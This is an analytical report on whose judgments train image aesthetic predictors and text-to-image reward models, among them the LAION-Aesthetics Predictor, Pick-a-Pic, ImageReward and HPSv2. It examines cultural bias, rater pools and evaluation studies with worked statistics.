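Workshops can't measure how often models fail or whether a new model is better, and Qadri and colleagues spoke to only 37 people. Discussion can also sway participants towards the most confident speaker's views. Qadri and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to scale and want it to complement ratings and automatic tests. Workshops could first establish what people object to, and larger rating studies could then measure how common each fault is.

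Some researchers have tried to turn community discussion into automatic scores. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants helped write scoring guides that an AI judge could apply to images of objects such as guide canes, saris and drums. The guides make the community's criteria explicit, but only those that people can put into words, and several of Qadri and colleagues' participants could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

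*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, by Microsoft researchers and others, describes scorers that avoid that difficulty by learning from examples. Three disability organisations each chose a lead, who consulted members about how they wanted to be shown and then rated up to 300 generated pictures. Models trained on each lead's ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 with that lead's scores for new pictures, compared with 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 for HPSv2. The advantage over the best ordinary scorer was smaller and not statistically significant. Each scorer also depends on one person's ratings, and when one lead rated pictures a second time, the weighted kappa between the two sets was only 0.54.

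## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the people whose ratings trained it

Judgments from people in many countries are slow to collect, so developers often use an aesthetic predictor instead, which is a model trained on people's ratings to score how attractive an image is. One of the most widely used is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, released in 2022 by LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI research. The predictor's scores helped decide which pictures trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to grade generated images. The ratings used to train it came mostly from English-speaking photographers and about 300 AI enthusiasts.

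### How a picture gets its score

The calculation is very simple. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, turns a picture into a list of 768 numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

The x's are CLIP's numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b to bring the scores as close as possible to people's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The formula has no term for the prompt, the picture's purpose or the viewer, so none of these affects the score. If CLIP produces nearly the same numbers for two pictures, their scores will also be nearly the same, even if people like one much more.

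LAION's founder, the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor on his own. As Schuhmann (2022) explains in *LAION-Aesthetics*, he also tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the simple one because he thought it picked out the most appealing pictures when he used it to rank images from the web. The result therefore depended on his taste as well as the raters'.

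Schuhmann used the predictor to score 2.37 billion web images with English captions and released subsets with different minimum scores. About 600 million images, a quarter of the total, scored 5 or more. Only 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1.1 without the aesthetic filter, then continued training on images with a predicted aesthetic score above 5. For version 1.4, about 63% of all training steps used the filtered images. The filter for most of those steps also removed small images and ones that probably had watermarks.

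Researchers were still using the predictor in 2026. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* used it to check that a new training method hadn't made generated pictures less attractive. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) used it as part of a reward for rewriting prompts. If a rewritten prompt raises the picture's score by one point and the picture matches the original prompt equally well, the reward is 2.7 times as large. *Moonworks Lunara* (2026) compared image models by their average scores, and the top four averaged between 6.71 and 6.75.

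### The raters

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's history in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, using public documents, code and an unlisted ten-minute video they found on LAION's Discord server. Schuhmann had combined three sets of ratings.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 255,530 (60%) | 146,372 (34%) | 26,730 (6%) |
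| Type of image | Photographs from online competitions | AI-generated pictures | Logos and similar web images |
| Raters | Users of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| What the score measured | Quality for a competition theme | Appeal on its own | Appeal on its own |

The predictor learned from each picture's average rating, so one AI enthusiast's rating of a picture counted as much as the average of 210 photographers' votes on another. At most 312 people supplied the ratings for 40% of the training images. The 50 most active raters gave 87% of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, so they probably determined the scores of close to 30% of all the training images.

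The evidence about where these people lived is mostly indirect. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions describes its raters as largely Western, educated and from rich countries, though its creators didn't survey them, and warns that their tastes will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". For AVA, Taylor and colleagues point out that dpchallenge.com is in English and that less than a third of the world was online when its users cast the votes. The second point is fairly weak, since by 2012 China had far more internet users than the United States. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, checked dpchallenge.com's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

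Schuhmann describes the predictor as estimating how much people said they liked an image, but the photographers who rated AVA's images were voting in themed competitions. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that themes such as "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" had some of the lowest average scores. A predictor trained on these votes may therefore learn to give gloomy pictures low scores, even when they are well made.

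Averaging the votes also hides disagreement. Murray and colleagues found that unconventional photographs tended to divide voters. One picture entered under the theme "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, but comments suggested that many people found it funny and others may have found it rude. From the average alone, the predictor would learn to score the picture as mediocre. According to *Position* (2025), HPSv3, a newer scorer trained on people's preferences, also favours clean, polished pictures over deliberately unconventional ones.

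### The museum audit

Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, the minimum for LAION's most selective subset. None of these came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian, Ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. All the high-scoring works were by Western or Japanese artists. The researchers describe this as an "imperial gaze", meaning that the scores reflect white, Western tastes in art.

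The department figures in their paper allow a test of this explanation. The table gives a selection, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 (1.5%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 (0.4%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 (0.2%) |
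| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 (0.2%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 (0.003%) |
| Africa, Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

Asian Art had more of the top-scoring images than any other department, but it is also one of the largest. About 0.2% of its images scored 6.5 or more, compared with 1.5% for European Paintings. That gap is consistent with a Western bias, but the share of images scoring 6 or more was about the same in Asian Art as in the American Wing.

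The cultural explanation fits the lower half of the table much less well. Greek and Roman art has been central to Western taste for centuries, but it had the lowest median of all 19 departments. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or more. At that rate, the African, American and Oceanian department would be expected to have 0.16 such images, so it is unsurprising that it had none. Islamic art had a lower median than European sculpture, but more than three times the share of images scoring 6 or more.

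A preference for flat pictures would explain most of this. Of the 177 top images, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this preference may partly explain why some departments did badly. For a vase or a helmet, the score also depends on the museum's photograph, which often has a plain background, and the predictor cannot separate the quality of the photograph from that of the object.

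Flatness can't explain everything, though. The Met owns many Chinese, Korean and Indian paintings, and none reached 6.5. Two Japanese artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 60 woodblock prints, mostly landscapes, so the high scores are evidence about two printmakers more than about Japanese art. Taylor and colleagues say these scores still fit a Western bias, because Western artists have long been fascinated by Eastern styles. But if both high and low scores for Asian art count as signs of Western taste, the scores can't test for that bias. A better test would compare scores for flat pictures of similar subjects, such as Chinese, Persian and Dutch landscapes.

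### Paintings and captions

The researchers also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Most of the artists were Western and worked between the mid-1800s and mid-1900s, so the differences between styles here are mostly differences within Western art.

| Style or subject | Works | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
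| Romanticism | 7,019 | 5.87 | 5.3% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 0.1% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0% |
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |

Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored 6.5 or more, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's did. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard painted French street scenes, and 376 of their 384 works scored that high. If WikiArt classes all of these works as cityscapes, the two painters account for most of that category's lead. Without them, about 3.9% of cityscapes would have scored 6.5 or more, almost the same share as landscapes.

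These results are strong evidence of a preference for recognisable scenes and people. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the predictor a measure of photorealism, but this isn't quite right either, because Impressionist paintings scored as high as realist ones, and Hokusai's prints have outlines and areas of flat colour that don't look photographic.

For the caption analysis, the researchers counted words in the captions of LAION's own filtered images. They compared how often each word appeared in the subset scoring 6.5 or more with how often it would appear there by chance. Words for women, which appeared in 15,706 captions, were the most overrepresented. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also overrepresented. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were underrepresented. Some counts were tiny, including 20 captions for "lesbian" and 9 for "transgender".

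Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the "male gaze", the idea that Western art presents women for the pleasure of male viewers. Nudes are a standard example of such art but score low, which complicates this explanation. Portraits score well, so images whose captions mention women may score well partly because more of them are portraits. Comparing portraits of men with portraits of women would help separate the two explanations.

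Words are also a crude way to identify people. "White" appeared in 9,617 captions in the top subset, probably mostly as a colour, and "African" could describe an elephant. Even so, the filter clearly changed which words appeared in the captions. Whatever the reason, a developer who used the top subset would get a different mix of people from the one in the unfiltered images.

### What caused the low scores

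The audit is good evidence about which pictures score high, but much weaker evidence that the raters' culture is responsible. Taylor and colleagues traced how Schuhmann built the predictor, but they didn't change any part of it to see whether the scores changed. At least three things could have lowered the scores of Islamic or African art:

- **The raters' tastes.** Photographers and AI enthusiasts in the West may like such art less than other people would.
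- **The training pictures.** People rated competition photographs, AI images and logos, so they probably saw few museum objects. A low score for a Greek vase doesn't mean that any rater disliked one.
- **CLIP.** The predictor can use only the numbers CLIP supplies, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data it used to train CLIP. If CLIP captures little of what people value in calligraphy, better ratings may not help much.

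In a Delft master's thesis, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) looked directly for regional differences by asking crowd workers the same question Schuhmann describes. Offerman found that the workers' region didn't affect how much they liked pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores only partly matched their ratings, and the mismatches were clearest at the extremes. But the samples were small, and people who agree about buildings may still disagree about portraits or religious art.

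For its *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese technology company Baidu recruited people trained in art, design and photography, many of them from Chinese institutions, to judge 1,000 images. The predictor's rank correlation with their judgments was only 0.29. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), its rank correlation with people's ratings of visual quality was 0.44 on 168 generated images. The two studies used different images and questions as well as different raters, so the gap between the correlations can't be attributed to culture.

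Citing a few examples, Baidu's team also complained that the predictor overrated anime and casual snapshots. They blamed its training on AI-generated pictures, while Taylor and colleagues suggested that its preference for realism came from its training on photographs. Both guesses are reasonable, but anyone can easily find something in a mixed dataset that fits a pattern after the fact.

Baidu then trained its own scorer, starting from an existing model, ArtiMuse. Training on the new ratings raised the rank correlation with the art-school judgments from 0.43 to 0.74, so new training data can change a scorer's results a great deal. However, Baidu changed the mix of pictures as well as the raters, and it had raters choose between two pictures instead of scoring each one separately.

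For a cleaner test, researchers could have people in Cairo, Lagos and Jakarta rate the same training pictures, retrain the LAION predictor on those ratings without changing CLIP or the formula, and score the Met's collection again. If Islamic and African art rose relative to European sculpture, the original raters' tastes would explain part of the gap. If the order barely changed, the training pictures or CLIP would be more likely causes. The researchers would also need to retrain the predictor on ratings from a second group of Western AI enthusiasts, because when 50 people supply such a large share of the scores, replacing them with any other 50 could change the results.

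Even if the order didn't change, that wouldn't show that people everywhere agree about museum art, because the raters would have judged hardly any of it. A second experiment could add museum objects to the training pictures and have both groups rate them.

### Several measures instead of one

Taylor and colleagues argue that a single number can't represent something as subjective as beauty. Instead of a better universal score, they want developers to use several measures that describe a picture without ranking its worth. A developer could report how realistic a model's pictures are, or how well it handles a particular visual tradition, and let users choose. AVA already contains some descriptions of this kind, since Murray and colleagues labelled some of its photographs with 14 styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. Companies may have little reason to adopt such measures, because a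 single score makes it easier to advertise a model as the best.

Descriptive measures would make the choice of values visible, but a developer filtering billions of images would still have to decide how much realism to keep. Someone would also have to judge how well a picture represents a tradition, and in the workshops in South Asia, people from the same country disagreed about that.

In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna (2023) proposes the more direct remedy of collecting ratings from people in the Global South, people from marginalised cultures and people who don't use image generators. Taylor and colleagues are more cautious about inclusion, warning that adding more pictures of a group to training data can harm its members, for example by making it easier to generate sexual images of women without their consent. Many of the pictures in LAION's top subset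 also came from independent artists, who now compete with image generators for work. The researchers didn't measure whether the aesthetic filter made either problem worse.

A developer could ask more people to rate pictures, such as residents of Lagos, without collecting more pictures of them. But retraining the filter on their ratings would change which pictures it selects from the web, and the people in those pictures would have had no say in the selection.

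## Who rated the data behind current reward models, and a test in Southeast Asia

Unlike the LAION predictor, most reward models for image generation learn from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Many of those choices come from three 2023 datasets, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPSv2, whose creators recruited quite different people. Later teams have also used artists and language models, as well as a method that needs no votes.

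### Website users, contractors and artists

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people with a Gmail or Discord account could generate pictures. Users typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one. The researchers advertised the site on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and 6,394 unpaid users made 968,965 judgments. PickScore, the reward model they trained on part of this data, is still commonly used to score generated pictures.

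The other two teams hired annotators. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a data annotation company and collected 136,892 comparisons. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) recruited 57 contractors, whose rankings gave 798,090 choices. For its successor, *HPSv3* (2025), annotators had to pass a test based on the choices of 20 professional artists. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did the labelling themselves, for a much smaller test set of 3,725 comparisons.

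| Dataset | Who judged | What they did | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 website users, country and language not stated | Chose between two pictures for their own prompt | Ties allowed, and counted as half a win each in training |
| ImageReward | Company annotators, most with a college-level education | Rated match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked 4 to 9 pictures | Inspectors checked each annotation and sent invalid ones back |
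| HPSv2 | 50 labellers and 7 checkers | Ranked pictures by preference | One ranking per training group, ten per test group |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who passed the artists' test, plus Discord users for Midjourney pictures | Chose on beauty, match with the prompt and coherence | 9 to 19 annotators per pair in the main set, with only high-confidence pairs kept |
| Omni-Reward test set | Three PhD students in computer science, all authors of the paper | Wrote criteria in English, then chose under each one | Dropped 15% of samples |

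Wu and colleagues fairly argue that knowing their annotators' backgrounds makes their data more transparent than anonymous internet votes. Their table covers gender, age, education and employment, none of which would help a developer compare countries. It lists 32 women and 25 men, and only seven of the 57 were in the oldest age band, 35 or above.

Most of LAION's votes probably reflect Western taste, but the others may not. Xu's team worked in Beijing, and most of Wu's team worked in Hong Kong and mainland China. These locations are a reason to check before calling a reward model Western, though they aren't evidence of where the annotators lived or grew up.

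Pick-a-Pic's users had an advantage over hired annotators because they knew what they had wanted from the prompt. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. On a measure that gives half credit for some ties, these people scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random answers. The researchers call PickScore's result "superhuman", but note that the people were guessing at a stranger's intentions. If the researchers' friends and colleagues did only modestly better than chance, contractors who judge pictures for other people's prompts probably miss a lot too, even when they share the users' culture.

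The website's users also chose what the images would show. The sample prompts in the paper include a panda bear as a mad scientist, Darth Vader and a ninja teddy bear. Votes on such pictures can teach a reward model about lighting and anatomy, but probably not much about weddings in Gujarat. Some users voted far more than others. In training, Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to prompts that were repeated often, but they did not do the same for users who voted often.

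### How disagreement drops out

On average, any two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 65.3% of comparisons, which is a kappa of about 0.31 if chance agreement was 50%. The team had already rejected applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. For the test set, they then chose prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. ImageReward's test accuracy of 65.1% therefore partly measures how well it predicts the choices of people who share its developers' judgments.

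Wu and colleagues tolerated more disagreement when hiring raters. Applicants ranked 300 groups of pictures, and checkers compared the rankings with their own. An applicant who often differed from the checkers could still get the job by explaining their choices well. But in the training data, only one person ranked each group of four pictures. Each ranking gives six pairwise choices, so the 107,515 rankings produced 645,090 choices.

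The test set is more informative, because ten people ranked each group. Their agreement ranged from about 62% to 93%, depending on which two image generators they were comparing. People agreed most when one generator was much better than the other. As generators improve and obvious failures disappear, differences in taste should therefore account for more of the votes.

HPSv3's entry test selects annotators for taste as well as care. Annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. By the binomial formula, someone who matches the artists on 80% of all pairs would pass about 63% of the time, while a careful person whose taste differs enough to match them on only 65% would pass about 12% of the time.

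The filter applied after voting could matter more. The researchers trained HPSv3 on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If that means the share of annotators who agreed, a pair needed a unanimous vote, because one dissenter among 19 lowers agreement to 94.7%. Suppose two groups always make opposite choices on certain pairs, and 10% of annotators belong to the smaller group. About 39% of those pairs would pass the filter with nine annotators each, and about 14% with 19. Almost all the pairs that passed would be labeled with the larger group's choice. Asking more people would remove more of the contested pairs without adding the smaller group's choices to the training data.

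### Old votes in new models

Researchers still use the 2023 votes. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on Pick-a-Pic and tests on HPSv2's test set, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) uses the original version to fit personal rewards for the dataset's 631 most active users, which is possible because Pick-a-Pic includes an anonymous label for each user. The pictures in these datasets came from generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, so many of the votes probably concern faults that current models seldom make.

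Details about the raters can get lost when one team reuses another's dataset. *Towards General Preference Alignment* attributes HPSv2's judgments to 25,205 annotations from a Discord community. That description fits the first HPS dataset, which Wu and colleagues say contained about 25,000 choices by Discord users. The 57 contractors made the choices in HPSv2.

Summaries can also describe the raters in a single word. Jin and colleagues compare 13 test sets for reward models and list the source of each set's labels as "Human", "GPT" or both. The test sets for VisionReward and MM-RLHF, two newer preference projects, have 2,000 and 170 items, and both are listed as "Human". UnifiedReward's judgments come from several pools, so a developer who wants to know whose taste such a model learned has to trace each pool.

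### Preferences written by a model

Jin and colleagues built their training data separately from their test set. About 248,000 of the 317,000 training pairs come from existing datasets, including 50,000 from the HPSv2 dataset. The largest source is RLAIF-V, a collection of 83,000 pairs based on feedback from AI models.

For the remaining 69,000 pairs, the researchers gave GPT-4o two existing outputs and had it write a preference that would favour one of them, along with the matching label. Three other models then checked whether the label followed from the preference. The reward model takes a preference as an extra input, so it can score the same two outputs differently when the preference changes.

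This could help with the market photo from the start of the report. The reward model could favour the description of the stalls when the instruction is "describe the setting" and the description of the seller when it is "describe the person", so neither group would have to outvote the other. But users would have to state their preference, and people often can't state what they take for granted. For example, someone who expects a sacred fire at a wedding may notice only afterwards that it is missing.

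The three checking models can catch a label that contradicts its instruction, but their agreement doesn't show that anyone holds the preference GPT-4o wrote. If all four models have little information about a custom, they may all give the same wrong answer. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't add people with different experiences, although it can make the dataset look larger and more consistent.

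Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their three human annotators lacked demographic diversity. They argue that explicit criteria limit the problem, because annotators judge which output meets a written standard rather than which one they like. This is convincing for a criterion such as the number of people in a picture, but less so for "festive" or "respectful", because people can agree that a picture should be festive and still disagree about whether it is. Agreement among the annotators was much higher than in the ten-country study (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701), but they were colleagues from the same field who had written the criteria themselves.

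### Scoring without votes

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a reward model trained without human preference labels. The researchers took captions from the web and changed one fact in many of them, for example turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They then trained the model to score the original caption higher than the altered one. To make pairs of images, they changed a word in a prompt and generated a picture from each version, using the same random starting point.

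Almost all of the model stays fixed during training. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, and the only part that learns is a set of weights, w, which combines those numbers into a score. Let d be the original caption's numbers minus the altered caption's. With a simple penalty on large weights, the ideal result satisfies

w = (β/λ) × average of [m(d) × d]

where m(d) is the probability the scorer still gives to the wrong order, and β and λ are constants the researchers choose. The weights are thus an average of the differences between originals and alterations, with the hardest pairs counting most. If every alteration changes a colour, the score will mostly track whether colours are right. Real training only approximates this result, but it explains why the list of alterations matters so much.

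The researchers tested this by dividing the alterations into those CLIP could detect and those it couldn't, then training one scorer on each set. The two scorers did about equally well on a standard test of reward models, but differed by 6.4 points in judging which captions contained invented details.

The largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one test and at least matched it on two others, so useful scoring doesn't always require new votes. People still influenced the result by writing the captions and labelling the data that the researchers used to choose which layer of Qwen3-VL to read. The researchers also chose which kinds of words to alter, mainly colours, numbers, sizes and positions. None of those alterations would teach a scorer that a New Year table should hold osechi rather than sushi. Someone who knew the custom could add that substitution, which would take much less work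 than collecting thousands of votes.

In a further experiment, the researchers used human captions as the good examples and a model's captions as the bad ones. The scorer got 36% on a test where guessing would give about 50%. The two kinds of caption differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the scorer learned those differences too. The same could happen if a developer marked one country's captions as good and another's as bad.

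### Typical pictures and correct ones

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic scorers favour a typical-looking picture over a correct one. One prompt described an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach and one branch. The other showed a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong. In pairs showing people, the typical picture followed common associations between traits such as wealth or intellect and religion, nationality or sexual orientation.

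Six annotators from several countries judged 900 pairs, 300 of each kind. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct picture.

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% | 28% |

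A scorer that couldn't detect the error and didn't favour typical pictures would score about 50%, give or take 6 points. PickScore and HPSv2 scored far below that, which is good evidence that they give typical pictures higher scores. ImageReward's results for animals and people are harder to interpret. It may have missed the errors altogether, or detected some of them while also favouring typical pictures.

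The bias could come from the web images and captions CLIP was trained on, rather than from the human votes. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP without any preference training, did as badly as PickScore and HPSv2, which both started from versions of CLIP. Preference training may even have reduced the bias slightly, but the scorers don't all use the same version of CLIP, so the comparison is rough.

Roy and colleagues also trained their own scorer on 12,000 such pairs. It chose the correct picture 91–98% of the time, more often than the human majority did, but its kappa with the human choices was only about 0.2. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers from both sides fall into one category, but the result still suggests that a scorer can do very well on this test without judging pictures as people do.

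What counts as typical also depends on where people live. The test treats a tuk-tuk as an unusual vehicle and a car or bicycle as a typical one, but tuk-tuks are common in Bangkok. Roy and colleagues accept that some of their associations, particularly those about people, may be Western-centric. This doesn't affect the correct answers, since a picture with the wrong number of branches is wrong everywhere. But a scorer that favours typical pictures will penalise correct pictures of unfamiliar things, and things common in one country may be rare in its training data.

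### Five hundred pairs from Southeast Asia

*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) compares four reward models with existing human ratings of images from a regional project, to choose one for filtering training data for Southeast Asia. The researchers drew 500 random pairs of images in which one had a higher human score, and counted how often each model also scored that image higher.

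| Reward model | Agreed with the human ratings | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 46.6% | 42–51% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% | 40–49% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% | 35–44% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% | 34–43% |

With 500 pairs, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, so VisionReward's result is consistent with guessing and the other three are below chance. The true error may be slightly larger, because random pairs can reuse the same picture.

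HPSv2's choices matched the human ratings only 38% of the time. If its scores had nothing to do with those ratings, it should have matched them about half the time, so something that raised its scores must have tended to go with lower human ratings.

Cultural taste may explain the result, but so may the difference between real photographs and generated pictures. The ratings come from *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 paper doesn't specify which of that project's ratings it used, but it most likely used a set that mixes real photographs with pictures from four image generators. Annotators scored each picture from 1 to 3 for correctness and naturalness. The lowest naturalness score was for pictures that looked machine-made. The photographs got nearly perfect scores, while the generated pictures did badly.

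The reported totals are consistent with each source supplying a fifth of the pictures. In that case, 32% of random pairs would contain one photograph and one generated picture, and the human ratings would nearly always favour the photograph. A reward model that scored the photograph higher in only one in six of those pairs, and did no better than chance on the rest, would agree with the ratings 39% of the time, almost exactly the rate for ImageReward and HPSv2.

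An earlier study gives some reason to expect such a preference. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank pictures from nine generator settings, and the rankings correlated at −0.90 with a standard measure of resemblance to real photographs. The researchers think people liked the more vivid pictures, which look less like ordinary snapshots. UnifiedReward's scores also correlated positively with human ratings in the ten-country study, where every picture was AI-generated. A test on generated pictures alone would show whether the photographs caused the reversal here.

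Several other features of the test make its results hard to interpret:

- **Ties.** The researchers excluded pairs with equal human scores, but counted equal scores from a reward model as failures. If UnifiedReward gave equal scores to 12% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would get 44%. Exact ties should be rare for ImageReward and HPSv2, which produce finely graded scores.
- **Mixed ratings.** The researchers averaged the human scores across categories. A picture could therefore win because it looked natural, even if it was the less accurate of the two.
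- **Few raters.** In the likeliest set, one person rated all the food, another the landmarks and a third the traditions. About two-thirds of random pairs would then compare scores from two different people, who may not have been equally strict.
- **Unclear text.** The paper doesn't specify what text the reward models received or whether both pictures in a pair had the same prompt. If the prompts differed, the scores weren't reliably comparable.

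Random noise from different raters or prompts would pull the results towards 50%, so it can't easily explain 38%. A bias towards typical pictures could explain it, if a generic plate of rice scored higher than a correct picture of a local dish. But nobody from outside the region rated the same 500 pairs, and people in Canada or Brazil might also have preferred the real photographs. The reward models would then have disagreed with people in general, not just Southeast Asians.

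Cahyawijaya and colleagues still used UnifiedReward to filter their regional data, keeping items that scored 3 or higher. VisionReward had agreed with the ratings slightly more often, but UnifiedReward processed large batches faster. Choosing by speed was reasonable, since the 2.4-point difference between the models is within the sampling error. Using either as a filter is harder to justify from this test. However, the 44% doesn't show that the filter removed more good items than bad ones, because it scored different material against a fixed threshold. The adapted models improved on regional tests, but the researchers didn't report results for a model trained on unfiltered data, so we can't tell whether the filter helped.

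## Reward models trained for more than one cultural group

The four reward models in the Southeast Asian test give a picture the same score regardless of who will see it. Developers who want to serve several groups can train one model on judgments from a more balanced pool of people, train a model whose scores change with the group, or train a regional model and blend it with a global one.

### What each design optimises

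A reward model of any of these kinds can start from Bradley-Terry training, which minimises the average of this loss over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here x is the prompt or photograph, y₊ is the output the annotator chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function.

A single score from a balanced pool uses this formula unchanged. The developer only changes who supplies the pairs, or gives more weight to pairs from smaller groups. Developers can also add a penalty for treating groups unequally. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty for text, to encourage the model to give equal treatment to answers that represent different groups' views.

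They first compared nine text reward models with the choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and over 1,500 people from around the world. The gap between the religious groups whose choices a model matched most and least often was 8 to 16 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 for gender. Religion has more categories, some of them small, so chance will widen its gap more. One model's 10-point gap by religion wasn't statistically significant.

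In the market photo example, everybody got description A even when the model was trained on a pool split equally between the groups. If a penalty made the two descriptions' scores equal, the model would write each one half the time. Each group would then get its preferred description 50% of the time, which is fairer but slightly worse overall than the 55% from giving everyone A.

An adjustable score has the group, g, as an extra input:

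loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊, g) − r(x, y₋, g))

Training a separate copy of the reward model for each group has much the same effect. Description A can score higher for group 1 and description B for group 2, provided each user's group is known.

For the blended design, the developer trains a copy of the global model on regional data, then averages the numbers inside the two models:

θ = m × θ(regional) + (1 − m) × θ(global)

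θ stands for all of a model's weights, and m is the regional share. The developer chooses the m that maximises (1 − a) × regional performance + a × global performance, where a is the importance of keeping the model good everywhere else. A blended reward model still gives each output one score, but a developer can use different blends in different regions.

### A reward model for implicit expectations

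*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Bo-An Chang and Yu-Chih Chen, July 2026) describes an image reward model trained on the ten-country ratings from Nayak and colleagues. The data consists of pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, and the picture with the higher human score counts as preferred. Chang and Chen dropped the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest scores, which left 3,323. They used about 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the model and 15% for the final test.

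The preferences come from separate ratings of the two pictures rather than a direct choice between them, and raters from the same country often disagreed, so some of the labels are probably noise. Dropping the closest pairs removes part of that noise, but also the cases where people's judgments differ most subtly.

The model works in four steps:

1. It starts from Phi-3.5-vision, a fairly small Microsoft model that turns a picture into many lists of numbers, each describing part of it.
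2. A fixed instruction comes before every prompt. It tells the model to consider family life, greetings, dining etiquette, religion and festivals, and to penalise generic stereotypes.
3. After processing the prompt and the picture, the model uses its final summary to look back at the early lists, which still contain small details such as utensils and gestures.
4. A last layer turns the result into a score.

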